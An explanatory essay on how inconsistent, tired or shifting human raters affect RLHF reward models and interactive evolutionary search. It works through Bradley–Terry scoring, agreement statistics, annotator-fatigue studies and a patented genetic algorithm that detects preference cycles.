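# Noisy human ratings and the models trained to replace them

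## Learning from human ratings, and why good ratings are scarce

Learning from human ratings is a way to train or steer an AI system when nobody can write a formula for what makes an output good. People score the system's outputs or choose the better of two, and their ratings steer what it produces next. But people are slow, and they tire, disagree with one another, and contradict themselves. Engineers therefore often fit a second model, called a surrogate model, to the ratings they already have and use it in place of the rater to predict the rest.

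An engineer who wants a lighter bracket can weigh it, but there is no comparable way to measure whether a melody is pleasing or an answer is helpful. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on problems of this sort, from lighting for computer graphics to fitting hearing aids, in which users have to judge the results by eye or ear. Replacing that judgment with an approximate formula is risky. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A simple formula will capture the task only roughly, so the robot may satisfy the formula without satisfying its owner, who can recognize a well-scrambled egg on sight. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly notes that for chatbots, telling a good answer from a bad one is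 far easier than writing a good one.

### Two settings with a part in common

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate designs, discards the weak ones, and recombines and alters the rest to make the next generation. Candidates are usually scored with a formula called the fitness function, but in interactive evolution a person judges them instead. The practice goes back to Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 bred insect-like line drawings by picking the ones he preferred. SBART, a later program that Takagi describes, shows the user 20 images, recombines the equations behind the user's favourites to make 20 new images, and repeats until the user is satisfied. In other systems, the user gives scores. For example, the University of Illinois patent *Methods and systems for interactive computing* describes Faceprints, in which a witness rates computer-made faces on a ten-point scale for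 their likeness to a suspect.

The other setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning trains a model, the policy, by trial and reward, and in RLHF the reward comes from human ratings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that became standard for language models. They hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

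1. The contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings, that is, a surrogate model whose predicted score serves as a reward.
3. The policy answered a further 31,000 prompts and learned from the reward model's scores. No person rated these answers.

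RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot. According to Lambert, it matters most for style and subtle preferences, while a separate kind of reinforcement learning is used for tasks with checkable answers.

Interactive evolution can also use a surrogate, a program that learns from the scores a user has given and predicts the scores of candidates the user has not seen. Like a reward model, a surrogate models the rater, but it usually models one person. That person keeps looking at the results and can reject a bad guess, so a mistake mostly wastes their time. A reward model usually merges the ratings of many people, and the policy trains against it for long stretches without anyone checking each output, so its mistakes become part of what the policy learns to do.

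### Scores and comparisons

Scores can show how far apart two outputs are, but much less precisely than the scale implies. Takagi observed that nobody can reliably tell a 62 from a 63 on a hundred-point scale, and that deciding between them is tiring. In his group's tests, scales of five or seven levels tired users less. The coarser scores slowed the search, but in simulation the slowdown became significant only after tens or hundreds of generations, and few users get that far. Users also judge each candidate against the others on the screen, so a 7 from an early generation may not mean the same as a 7 from a late one.

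A pairwise comparison needs no rating scale, because the person only says which of two outputs is better. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning. A knockout tournament among 16 candidates takes just 15 comparisons, but it reliably identifies only the winner, because the second-best candidate may have lost to the best one in the first round. In a later talk, Takagi said the best available form of interactive evolution was one built on paired comparisons, since it tired users less and converged faster.

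A comparison doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is, or whether either answer is any good. The preferred answer may just be the less wrong of two wrong ones. Some laboratories ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-step scale, but Lambert notes that they have still reduced the reply to a win or loss before training. Comparisons and numerical ratings also don't always agree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a classic finding from psychology, the preference reversal, in which people choose A over B when they see both but give B the higher number.

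### From choices to a score

Training needs numbers, so something has to turn a pile of wins and losses into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper of 1952. It gives each output a positive strength and sets

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b),

where a and b are the two strengths. An output of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Machine learning usually works with the logarithm of the strength, which is the score, and the formula then becomes

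P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is A's score minus B's. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

Suppose A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0. Then raters prefer A to B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and B to C with the same probability. They prefer A to C, where the gap is 2, with probability 88%. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every score changes none of these probabilities. Fitting the model means working back from choices to scores. If raters chose A over B 73 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), almost exactly 1. A reward model does this with a neural network that computes the score from the output itself, so it can also score outputs that nobody has rated. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability it assigns to the choices people made, by lowering a loss equal to the negative log of that probability. When A is one point ahead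 of B, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater chose A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chose B.

The formula is an approximation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says explicitly that it is not claiming human values are literally a single number. Two of the formula's limitations matter for noisy ratings. First, it cannot represent a preference cycle. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces all three choices, and the model's best fit is to score the three equally and treat every choice as a coin toss. Second, it cannot distinguish disagreement between raters from indecision within each rater. Suppose that in one group of a hundred raters, 60 always prefer A and 40 always prefer B, while in another group of a hundred, each rater chooses A six times in ten. Both groups yield the same gap in scores,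 ln(60/40) or about 0.41, even though only the first group holds firm opinions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooled comparisons yield one score that depends on how the engineers sampled and combined the raters, rather than a neutral human preference.

### Agreement with others and with oneself

Telling those two groups apart requires two measurements. Inter-rater agreement is how often different people give the same judgement on the same item. Self-consistency is how often one person gives the same judgement when shown the item again. The standard way to measure self-consistency is to show some items twice, with a delay.

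Raw percentages flatter the raters, because two people who answered at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Take two raters who each judge the same 100 pairs of answers:

| | Rater 2 prefers A | Rater 2 prefers B | Total |
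|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 prefers B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 pairs, or 75%. Given their totals, they would both say A by chance on 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs and both say B on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, which makes 51%. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.49. Kappa falls further below raw agreement when both raters strongly favour the same answer. If both approve 90 items in 100 and they agree on 90 items in all, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa is only 0.44. The correction is smaller when the categories are more balanced, as in *CUA-SWE* (2026), where two reviewers of AI agents' work agreed on 28 of 32 cases, or 87.5%, for a kappa of 0.77. The same formula measures a rater's self-consistency if the table compares their first pass with their second.

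People are less consistent with themselves than researchers tend to assume. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 short texts, for example as offensive or not, and then label them again two weeks later. Different people agreed 66.7% of the time, and the same person agreed with their own earlier label 74.2% of the time. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so these figures describe hard cases. Still, a rater's inconsistency limits how accurately a surrogate can predict their choices. If a rater choosing between A and B picks A 85% of the time, independently each time, two of their choices will match about 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Even a perfect surrogate for that rater, predicting A every time, would be wrong 15% of the time.

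Abercrombie and colleagues proposed interpreting the two measures together. Raters who are consistent with themselves but disagree with one another probably have different perspectives, whereas raters who are also inconsistent with themselves probably face an ambiguous item or are doing poor work. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) seems to show the first pattern. Its raters judged how similar two responses were in meaning, and agreement between them was weak (0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa suited to ordered scales). Yet every repeated rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale, though that is a lenient test of consistency. The proposed interpretation also remains a conjecture. When two researchers sorted the texts in the crowdworker study into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their labels did not explain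 the measured agreement, and the researchers hardly agreed with each other on the labels.

### Where inconsistency comes from

Ratings can contradict each other for at least four reasons, and it is impossible to tell which from the contradiction alone. The simplest is carelessness. A rater may misread an answer or hit the wrong key, even when one output is obviously better. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for such mistakes, because its predicted chance that a rater prefers the worse output approaches zero as the gap between the outputs' scores grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, whatever the gap.

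Tired raters make more slips and take less care. Fatigue also makes inconsistency harder to measure, because showing items twice lengthens the job. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), following the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, lists distraction and the tendency to relax standards when tired among the biases that retesting can worsen.

A rater's standard can also change over time, even when each judgement is careful and sincere. Someone who has seen fifty designs may want something different from what they wanted after five. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more closely than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own old ones. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, and the two had apparently moved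 towards a shared idea of the task. In practice, changing standards are hard to separate from fatigue because both effects grow with time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports lower agreement where annotators had spread their work over more days, which either could explain.

Lastly, the rater may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues borrow two ideas from research on opinion surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever the question draws attention to, so "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices.

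Averaging several ratings removes much of the carelessness, and rest removes some of the fatigue. But if a rater's standard has changed, averaging blends two standards that the rater may never have held at once. Averaging non-attitudes gives a precise-looking number even though the rater has no settled opinion to measure. Label noise usually means a recorded judgement that differs from what the rater would say on careful reflection. This definition fits carelessness and fatigue well but fits non-attitudes badly, because reflection may not produce a stable answer either.

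People can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the neutral term "human label variation" for cases where several answers are plausible or the question is subjective, and argues against discarding that variation. Ghafouri and colleagues point out, for example, that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could repeat their own ratings perfectly, so checking for self-consistency would not expose the misunderstanding. Clearer instructions would resolve it, but not a real difference in values, in which case the engineers have to decide whose ratings count. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this when they described their model as aligned to a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values at large.

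### The shortage in numbers

Even a perfectly consistent rater has limited time. According to the University of Illinois patent, an interactive search of moderate size may need from a few hundred to a few thousand evaluations, and users may tire within one or two hours, or sooner. At ten seconds per judgement, 2,000 evaluations take more than five and a half hours. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues needed only three to five seconds per pair, but the clips were only one or two seconds long. Even at four seconds each, 2,000 judgements would take over two hours. Rating each one three times to average out errors would triple the time.

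Reinforcement learning needs far more feedback, because a policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A thousand hours cut into two-second clips makes 900,000 pairs, and comparing them all at four seconds a pair would take a person another thousand hours. This is why Christiano and colleagues called using human feedback directly as a reward "prohibitively expensive". Text takes longer to judge than video. If ranking the outputs for one prompt took a minute, the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would have required 550 hours of reading. Preference data is also expensive to buy. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000 and expects buyers to throw out a good part of the early batches.

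In an early survey, Takagi called human fatigue the biggest remaining problem in interactive evolution and put the practical limit at 10 or 20 generations. He also described the remedy of having a surrogate model screen candidates for the user. In one design, the surrogate scores 200 candidates per generation, and the user sees only the best 10. Over 20 generations, the user rates 200 candidates instead of 4,000, which at ten seconds each takes about 33 minutes instead of eleven hours.

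The saving is real only if the surrogate picks the right ten, and Takagi's evidence on this was mixed. A related method, which arranged candidates on the screen by predicted score, predicted well in simulation but did not significantly reduce fatigue when his group tested it on people. He suspected that simple surrogates gave every feature equal weight, although eyebrows and mouths affect the impression of a face far more than hair does, and that old ratings became noise as the user's scale shifted. Four years later, Wang and Takagi (2005) were still trying to improve such predictions in *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics*, and still described fatigue as the field's biggest technological hurdle.

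## Annotators who tire: evidence from long labelling sessions

A file of ratings doesn't record how tired anyone was, so researchers have to infer fatigue from changes in annotators' speed and agreement over time. Practice, boredom or a change in the material can produce much the same pattern. The most detailed recent record is in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, published in May 2026, for which three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. The work is similar to rating an AI system's output, though not the same, because the annotator judges one short text after another for weeks.

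The students, all native speakers, practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements before labelling seven batches of 500. Each student labelled every tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate without seeing the others' labels, and the software recorded the time of each label. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible labels instead of estimating it from how often the raters used each label.

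Kappa was 0.76 for the whole dataset, which is excellent on the usual scale. But it fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with more than half of the drop between batches 4 and 5. With five labels, this means two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

Loss of interest fits the fall in agreement better than exhaustion does. So does competing work, since batch 5 coincided with university deadlines. Exhaustion is unlikely because a batch of 500 tweets takes only 75 minutes at the later median pace of about nine seconds a tweet, and the students took a month to finish the last one. Agreement fell even though they rested more as the campaign went on. Harder tweets don't seem to be the cause either. Kappa was nearly the same for short tweets (0.77) and long ones (0.73), although length doesn't reliably indicate irony, which often makes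 it hard to tell negative from neutral in Setswana political talk.

Most of the disagreement was between negative and neutral, with 1,448 conflicting pairs of labels, compared with 420 for positive and neutral. The paper is inconsistent about how this changed. In one passage, the negative–neutral confusion grows in the late batches, while in another it is stable and the decline is attributed to confusion across all the labels. The difference matters because carelessness should produce errors across all the labels, whereas an increase only between negative and neutral would suggest that somebody's idea of "neutral" had changed.

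### Longer runs of the same label

The researchers also looked for what they call autopilot by measuring runs, which are unbroken series of identical labels. For example, "neutral, neutral, negative" contains two runs with a mean length of 1.5. An annotator who has stopped weighing each tweet may repeat the previous answer, which would lengthen the runs. Mean run length rose from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in batches 6 and 7. The rise was steady for two annotators and weaker for the third. Runs of five or more also became more common from batch 5, when agreement dropped.

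But careful annotators produce runs too. If tweets arrive in random order and the labels have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, two neighbouring tweets get the same label with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, and

mean run length ≈ 1 / (1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)).

If an annotator judges each tweet independently, the average run of identical labels is 1.5 tweets when the three labels are equally common. It is 1.6 for the mix in the finished dataset, which is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. For a batch with 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral tweets, it would be 1.85, so a modest change in the mix could account for the whole rise.

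All three students labelled the same tweets, so a change in the tweets should have lengthened everyone's runs of identical labels by similar amounts. The runs did not lengthen by similar amounts, which is some evidence against that explanation. But an annotator who gradually labelled more tweets neutral would also produce longer runs, however carefully they read. Shuffling each annotator's labels within a batch and recomputing the run length can test for this. Only the excess over the shuffled figure depends on the order of the labels, and even that could reflect tweets grouped by topic. If the other annotators' labels form runs in the same places, the tweets are the more likely cause.

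### Annotators who worked at the same time

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. For the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute, kappa was 0.98. It was 0.80 both for gaps of a minute to an hour and for gaps of an hour to a day, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets with longer gaps. The researchers suggest that people who work together have similar energy levels and judge borderline cases similarly.

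Timing and batch order are hard to separate, however. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, so the simultaneous labels came mostly from the period when agreement was high anyway. Comparing tweets within a single batch would be a fairer test. Agreement also drops sharply once the gap passes one minute and then stays level for the rest of the day, which is odd if the cause is mood or drifting standards, since few people's standards change in ten minutes. Students who stayed within a minute of each other for hundreds of tweets may have been sitting together, and the software could not stop them from talking.

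The researchers recommend that all annotators finish a batch within the same 48 hours or so. This is easy to arrange and would probably raise kappa, but higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. Annotators who agree because they are in the same state may also make the same mistakes.

### Faster work and worse work

Annotators nearly always speed up as they work. The Setswana annotators went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine by batch 6. They sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement held steady, and agreement collapsed later, after their speed had levelled off. They also labelled the tweets they disagreed on no faster than the others.

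People guiding interactive evolution show a similar speed-up after only a handful of judgements. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures*, Ramírez, Romero and Ventura (2024) had nine participants guide a search for ways to divide a program into components. The search stopped three times and showed three designs at each stop. Participants spent less time per design as the session went on, and afterwards they tended to agree that they had paid more attention at the start (5.13 on a scale from 1 to 8). They tended to disagree that the session, which lasted under an hour, had been too long (3.44). Ramírez and colleagues attribute the speed-up to both falling interest and growing skill at reading the designs. The first design at each stop also took longer than the next two, which looks more like participants getting oriented than getting tired.

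*Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024) states in its conclusion that annotators show signs of fatigue after an hour, but its experiment gives this little support. Ten employees of a technology company labelled chatbot conversations for 25 minutes in a spreadsheet and 25 minutes in a new tool, so nobody labelled for a full hour. The paper reports no measure of fatigue, and every participant completed more labels in the second task than in the first.

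The best evidence against a general decline is much larger. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed about nine million annotations of images by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy barely moved between their first tasks and their last:

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
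|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking others' answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The checkers also got about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4. Accuracy meant agreement with a majority of other workers, so it could have missed a drift that all the workers shared. But when Hata and colleagues sent 15,000 items to new workers six months later, the new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time.

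These workers could stop whenever they liked, though, whereas the Setswana students had batches to finish. In a follow-up experiment, 267 workers could see their accuracy score and knew they needed 96% to have their work accepted, and 200 of them quit once they fell below it. Accuracy could therefore look steady among those who stay because tired or struggling workers leave. The analysis also measured time as a share of each worker's career on the task, so a dip late in each session, followed by recovery overnight, would be hard to see. Accuracy scores don't capture every drop in effort, either. About 7% of the people writing image descriptions began using stock phrases that were true of almost any picture.

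### Telling the causes apart

The order of items can change a rater's judgement even when the rater isn't tired. A mediocre answer looks better after a terrible one, and someone who has just marked four tweets as negative may feel that a neutral one is due. That second habit would shorten runs of identical labels, so it could partly mask autopilot. If every rater sees the items in the same order, they may all make the same error on the same item, and averaging their ratings won't remove it.

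A study can separate these effects if its designers plan for them:

| Possible cause | What it would look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Scattered errors that increase within a session | Compare ratings before and after a break |
| Practice | Faster answers with no loss of accuracy | Mix in items with known answers and time them |
| Order effect | Ratings that depend on the preceding items | Give each rater a different random order |
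| Drifting standard | Changes in one direction that survive a rest | Repeat a fixed set of items at intervals |

Random order is the most useful control, because it stops hard items from piling up at the end of a session and gives each item different neighbours for different raters. Researchers can then use repeated items to distinguish carelessness from drift. Suppose an annotator relabels 100 tweets and changes 20 of the labels. Ten changes from neutral to negative and ten the other way suggest carelessness or indecision. If 19 of the 20 go from neutral to negative, the annotator has probably moved the boundary between the two labels. Timestamps show when the annotator took breaks and whether the changes cluster late in a session.

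The Setswana researchers had the timestamps but no such repeats. They now recommend relabelling a few training tweets at the start of every batch, and pausing for discussion or rest if the mean run length exceeds 1.8. That threshold should depend on the mix of labels, since even a careful annotator would exceed it in a batch that was 60% neutral.

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that uses annotators' mood and tiredness to help choose who labels the next item. Its tests simulated two working days, with artificial annotators whose fatigue rose as they passed set numbers of annotations. These tests can show whether the system handles that pattern of fatigue, but not whether people tire in the same way.

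### Raters who go quiet

When feedback is voluntary, people can also stop giving it. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program released into the online chat community LambdaMOO. Cobot introduced users to each other, proposed topics and started word games, and users could reward or punish it for these actions. Over five months it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people. One person, whom the researchers call User M, supplied nearly a fifth of this feedback.

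Over those months, users gave Cobot less feedback overall, including fewer punishments, and its average reward fell. A falling average normally means that a reinforcement learning agent is getting worse, but some of these users had probably grown bored, since novelty counts for a lot in LambdaMOO. Others seem to have given less feedback because they were satisfied. User M liked a word game called a roll call, and Cobot learned to choose roll calls for M 99% of the time. M's feedback still declined, and Isbell and colleagues concluded that users saw no need to keep rewarding a program that already did what they wanted.

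The same decline appears over much shorter periods in TAMER, a method in which a trainer approves or disapproves of an agent's moves and the agent learns to predict those reactions. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that feedback rose early in training and then dropped sharply in all four versions of the experiment, including two in which trainers competed with one another. The decline was one reason for trying to read the trainers' facial expressions as well.

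*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) treats fading praise as a teaching strategy. Trainers praise a good move when it is new, then praise it less as the learner masters it, so their feedback depends on the learner's current behavior as well as the move. TAMER is based on the assumption that feedback depends only on the move. A surrogate model built on that assumption could wrongly lower its rating of a good move as praise for it fades.

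Paid raters who compare chatbot answers can't stop responding, because the job requires a choice for every pair. If they lose interest or become distressed, the effect has to show up in their choices.

### When many raters are in the same state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that working conditions may push raters' choices in a consistent direction, but they have no rater data of their own. They modify the Bradley–Terry model so that the gap between two answers' scores depends on the rater's state, meaning their current mood, attention and composure. The same rater may therefore be more likely to choose a given answer in one state than in another. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices learns an average over the states the raters were in.

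If raters normally choose A with probability p₀, and strain changes this by δ in a fraction f of judgements, the pooled probability is p₀ + fδ. In one of the paper's invented examples, strain affects 20% of judgements and raises the chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points, so an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions reduces random error, from about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent judgements to 0.16 with 100,000, but doesn't reduce the three-point shift. If strain pushed some raters towards A and others equally towards B, the shifts would cancel.

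Raters who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same upsetting material may give similar ratings, so each extra rater adds less information. The paper uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This makes the bias much harder to detect, although it doesn't make it larger. With 48 independent judgements, the random error is about seven percentage points, more than twice the shift in the example.

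A shift from 50% to 53% adds only 0.12 to the gap between two scores, but training a policy against those scores can magnify the effect. In the idealized case the paper analyses, the odds of producing A over B change by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. When λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem if the same tired raters had supplied them.

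The prediction is that distressed raters favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort and delay advice. The proposed audit puts 200 prompts to each model, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions, and measures how early and how heavily the answers validate the user's feelings. If the hypothesis is right, the extra validation should appear mainly on the distressing prompts. But a company could get the same result by deliberately training its model to comfort people in distress, so the audit can detect the pattern without identifying its cause. The planned pilot offers even less direct evidence about human raters, because it compares three training stages of Tülu 3, an open model for which GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the newly generated comparisons.

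A direct test would track individual raters to see whether their preference for comforting answers grows as they see more distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that this requires records that companies keep private. They also say that it would count against their hypothesis if raters' choices stayed stable over time, after adjusting for changes in topic, model version and instructions. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling. It doesn't show that people who rank chatbot answers experience the same strain, let alone that it changes their preferences.

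Fatigue has hardly been measured in pairwise preference work. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Du (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour among five annotators who chose between two responses, by 0.06 among five who used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 among five who set sliders for how far they supported and opposed each response. But Du doesn't define quality. If it ran from 0 to 1 and fell steadily, it would fall by 0.64 over an eight-hour day of choosing between responses, which is hard to believe. And with only five people in each group, one careless annotator could account for much of the difference between the methods.

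## A genetic algorithm that models its user and detects contradictions

A program that collects ratings during a live session can compare each new answer with earlier ones and react immediately. *Combating user fatigue in iGAs* (Llorà, Sastry and colleagues, 2005) proposed a form of interactive evolution that learns from the user's choices to ask fewer questions. The University of Illinois patent, which dates to a provisional filing in January 2006, describes the full method and adds a check for contradictions.

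The method is called the active interactive genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary search in which each candidate is a string of symbols, usually ones and zeros, that the program can recombine. The user sees two candidates at a time and says that the first is better, that the second is better, or neither. The session then runs in a loop:

1. The user compares a random starting set of candidates in a knockout tournament.
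2. The program records the choices as a graph and ranks the candidates.
3. It fits a surrogate model to the ranking.
4. It searches for new candidates that the surrogate scores highly.
5. It mixes these with some of the old candidates, shows them to the user in pairs, and returns to step 2.

### From choices to a ranking

Each candidate is a point in the graph, and each choice adds an arrow from the winner to the loser. Suppose a session starts with four candidates. The user prefers A to B and C to D, then A to C in the final. The next round introduces a new candidate, E, and the user calls it equal to B.

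A tie has no direction, so the program replaces it with arrows copied from the two candidates' other results. Any candidate that beat one of them now beats both, and any that lost to one loses to both. Because A beat B, and B tied with E, the program adds an arrow from A to E, even though the user never compared A and E.

Each candidate's score is the number of candidates it beats minus the number it loses to, counting both direct and indirect results. For example, if A beat C and C beat D, A also counts as beating D.

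| Candidate | Beats | Loses to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | none | 4 |
| C | D | A | 0 |
| B | none | A | −1 |
| E | none | A | −1 |
| D | none | A, C | −2 |

This turns four answers into a ranking of all five candidates, but part of the ranking is guesswork. As in any knockout tournament, the second-best candidate may have been eliminated early. B ranks below C only because C met D in the first round, while B met A. According to the patent, the ranking introduces some spurious relations.

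### Two requirements for the surrogate

The program next fits a support vector regression to the ranking. This method fits a line or curve and ignores errors below a chosen size. In the simplest version, the surrogate gives each position in the string a weight and adds up the weights of the positions where the candidate has a one.

According to the patent, a surrogate should preserve order, so that if the user prefers one candidate to another, the surrogate scores it higher. It should also extrapolate, ranking candidates sensibly even when they lie outside the range the user has judged.

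Some earlier surrogates scored a new candidate by averaging the scores of its nearest neighbours, the most similar candidates the user had already judged. This can rank candidates in the wrong order. In the patent's example, candidates lie along a line, quality equals position, and the user has judged the candidates at 40, 42 and 45. A new candidate at 41 gets the average of those three scores, (40 + 42 + 45) / 3, or 42.3, which wrongly ranks it above the candidate at 42.

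Extrapolation fails too, because candidates at 60 and 600 have the same three neighbours and get the same 42.3. These scores therefore cannot guide a search beyond the best candidates the user has already seen.

An upward-sloping straight line passes both tests, even if its predictions are badly off. The line 0.5x + 3 predicts 23.5 for the candidate at 41, 24 for the one at 42 and 33 for the one at 60. All three are far too low, but they are in the right order, and a search that selects by comparison uses only the order.

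A straight line extrapolates in one direction forever. If someone who likes a little echo on a voice chooses some echo over none, a line fitted to those choices will recommend as much echo as possible. A weighted sum also can't capture features that work only in combination. For such problems the patent suggests a polynomial surrogate, which can account for combinations but has more weights to learn, since a string of 32 symbols has 32 single weights but 496 possible pairs. Even without combinations, the number of judged candidates needed for a perfect ordering in simulations grew as the length of the string plus two, or about 34 for a 32-symbol string.

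### Searching without the user

The program runs a second search, called a compact genetic algorithm, to find candidates that the surrogate scores highly. This algorithm stores one probability for each position in the string instead of a population, and every probability starts at 0.5. The program draws two candidates at random from these probabilities and scores both with the surrogate. Wherever the two differ, it moves the probability a small step towards the symbol in the higher-scoring candidate. After many repetitions, most draws resemble the candidate that the surrogate scores highest.

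All of this happens between the user's choices, because the surrogate can score a candidate thousands of times faster than a person can. The program then draws new candidates from the final probabilities, half as many as it started with, and pairs them in a tournament with an equal number of old ones. The old candidates connect the new ones to the existing graph so that they can be ranked. If the surrogate's predictions were wrong, the new candidates lose, and the next surrogate learns from those losses.

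### A test with a known answer

The first experiment used OneMax, a standard test problem in which a string's score is the number of ones it contains. A single user completed ten runs at each of eight string lengths from 4 to 32. The user had no experience with evolutionary methods and did not know what the underlying problem was. The active method needed three to seven times fewer judgements than an ordinary interactive genetic algorithm.

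However, the researchers didn't test the ordinary version with a user. They calculated the number of judgements it would need, using formulas for how large a population a genetic algorithm needs and how long it takes to converge. A real user might have made mistakes and needed more judgements than the formulas predict, in which case the true saving would be larger. The ratio also depends on how good the comparison method is. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues reported a tenfold saving on OneMax with a different technique, in which the user occasionally picks a favourite from a small sample of a large population. They compared it with a standard interactive search that used a small population, so the two ratios don't show which technique is better.

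OneMax also suits this surrogate unusually well, because a string's quality is the number of ones it contains, which a weighted sum can represent exactly. The experiment therefore shows that the loop works when the surrogate has the right form and the user's standard doesn't change. Taste in music or speech may not meet either condition.

### How the program catches a contradiction

In the example with five candidates, the user's earlier answers put A above C and C above D. If the user now compares D with A and picks D, the arrows form a preference cycle, running from A to C to D and back to A. The program finds cycles by following the arrows out of each candidate and checking whether any path returns to that candidate.

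By default, the program then deletes the oldest judgement in the cycle, which here is C over D. D now beats A directly and beats B, C and E through A, so it moves from last place to first with a score of 4. A drops to 2, and B, C and E tie on −2.

Deleting the oldest answer makes sense if the user's standard has changed, because the latest answer reflects what they want now. But if the user pressed the wrong button, the program has kept the mistake and thrown away a good answer. Leaving the cycle in place would avoid that choice, but A, C and D would all score 2 and the program could no longer tell them apart. The patent mentions other options, such as asking the user or an expert to decide. Repeating the three comparisons in the cycle would often reveal a slip, but it would take three more questions.

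The program also computes a consistency score. With the default settings, it is

consistency = 1 − (candidates caught in cycles / all candidates).

In the example, A, C and D are in a cycle and B and E are not, so one answer lowers the score from 1 to 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. The score depends on how many candidates are in a cycle, not on how many mistakes the user made. If eight candidates form a chain from best to worst, one answer placing the worst above the best puts all eight in a cycle and lowers the score to 0. An answer placing the third above the first puts only three in a cycle, for a score of 0.625. If the user makes a mistake on a pair that no other answers connect, the score stays at 1.

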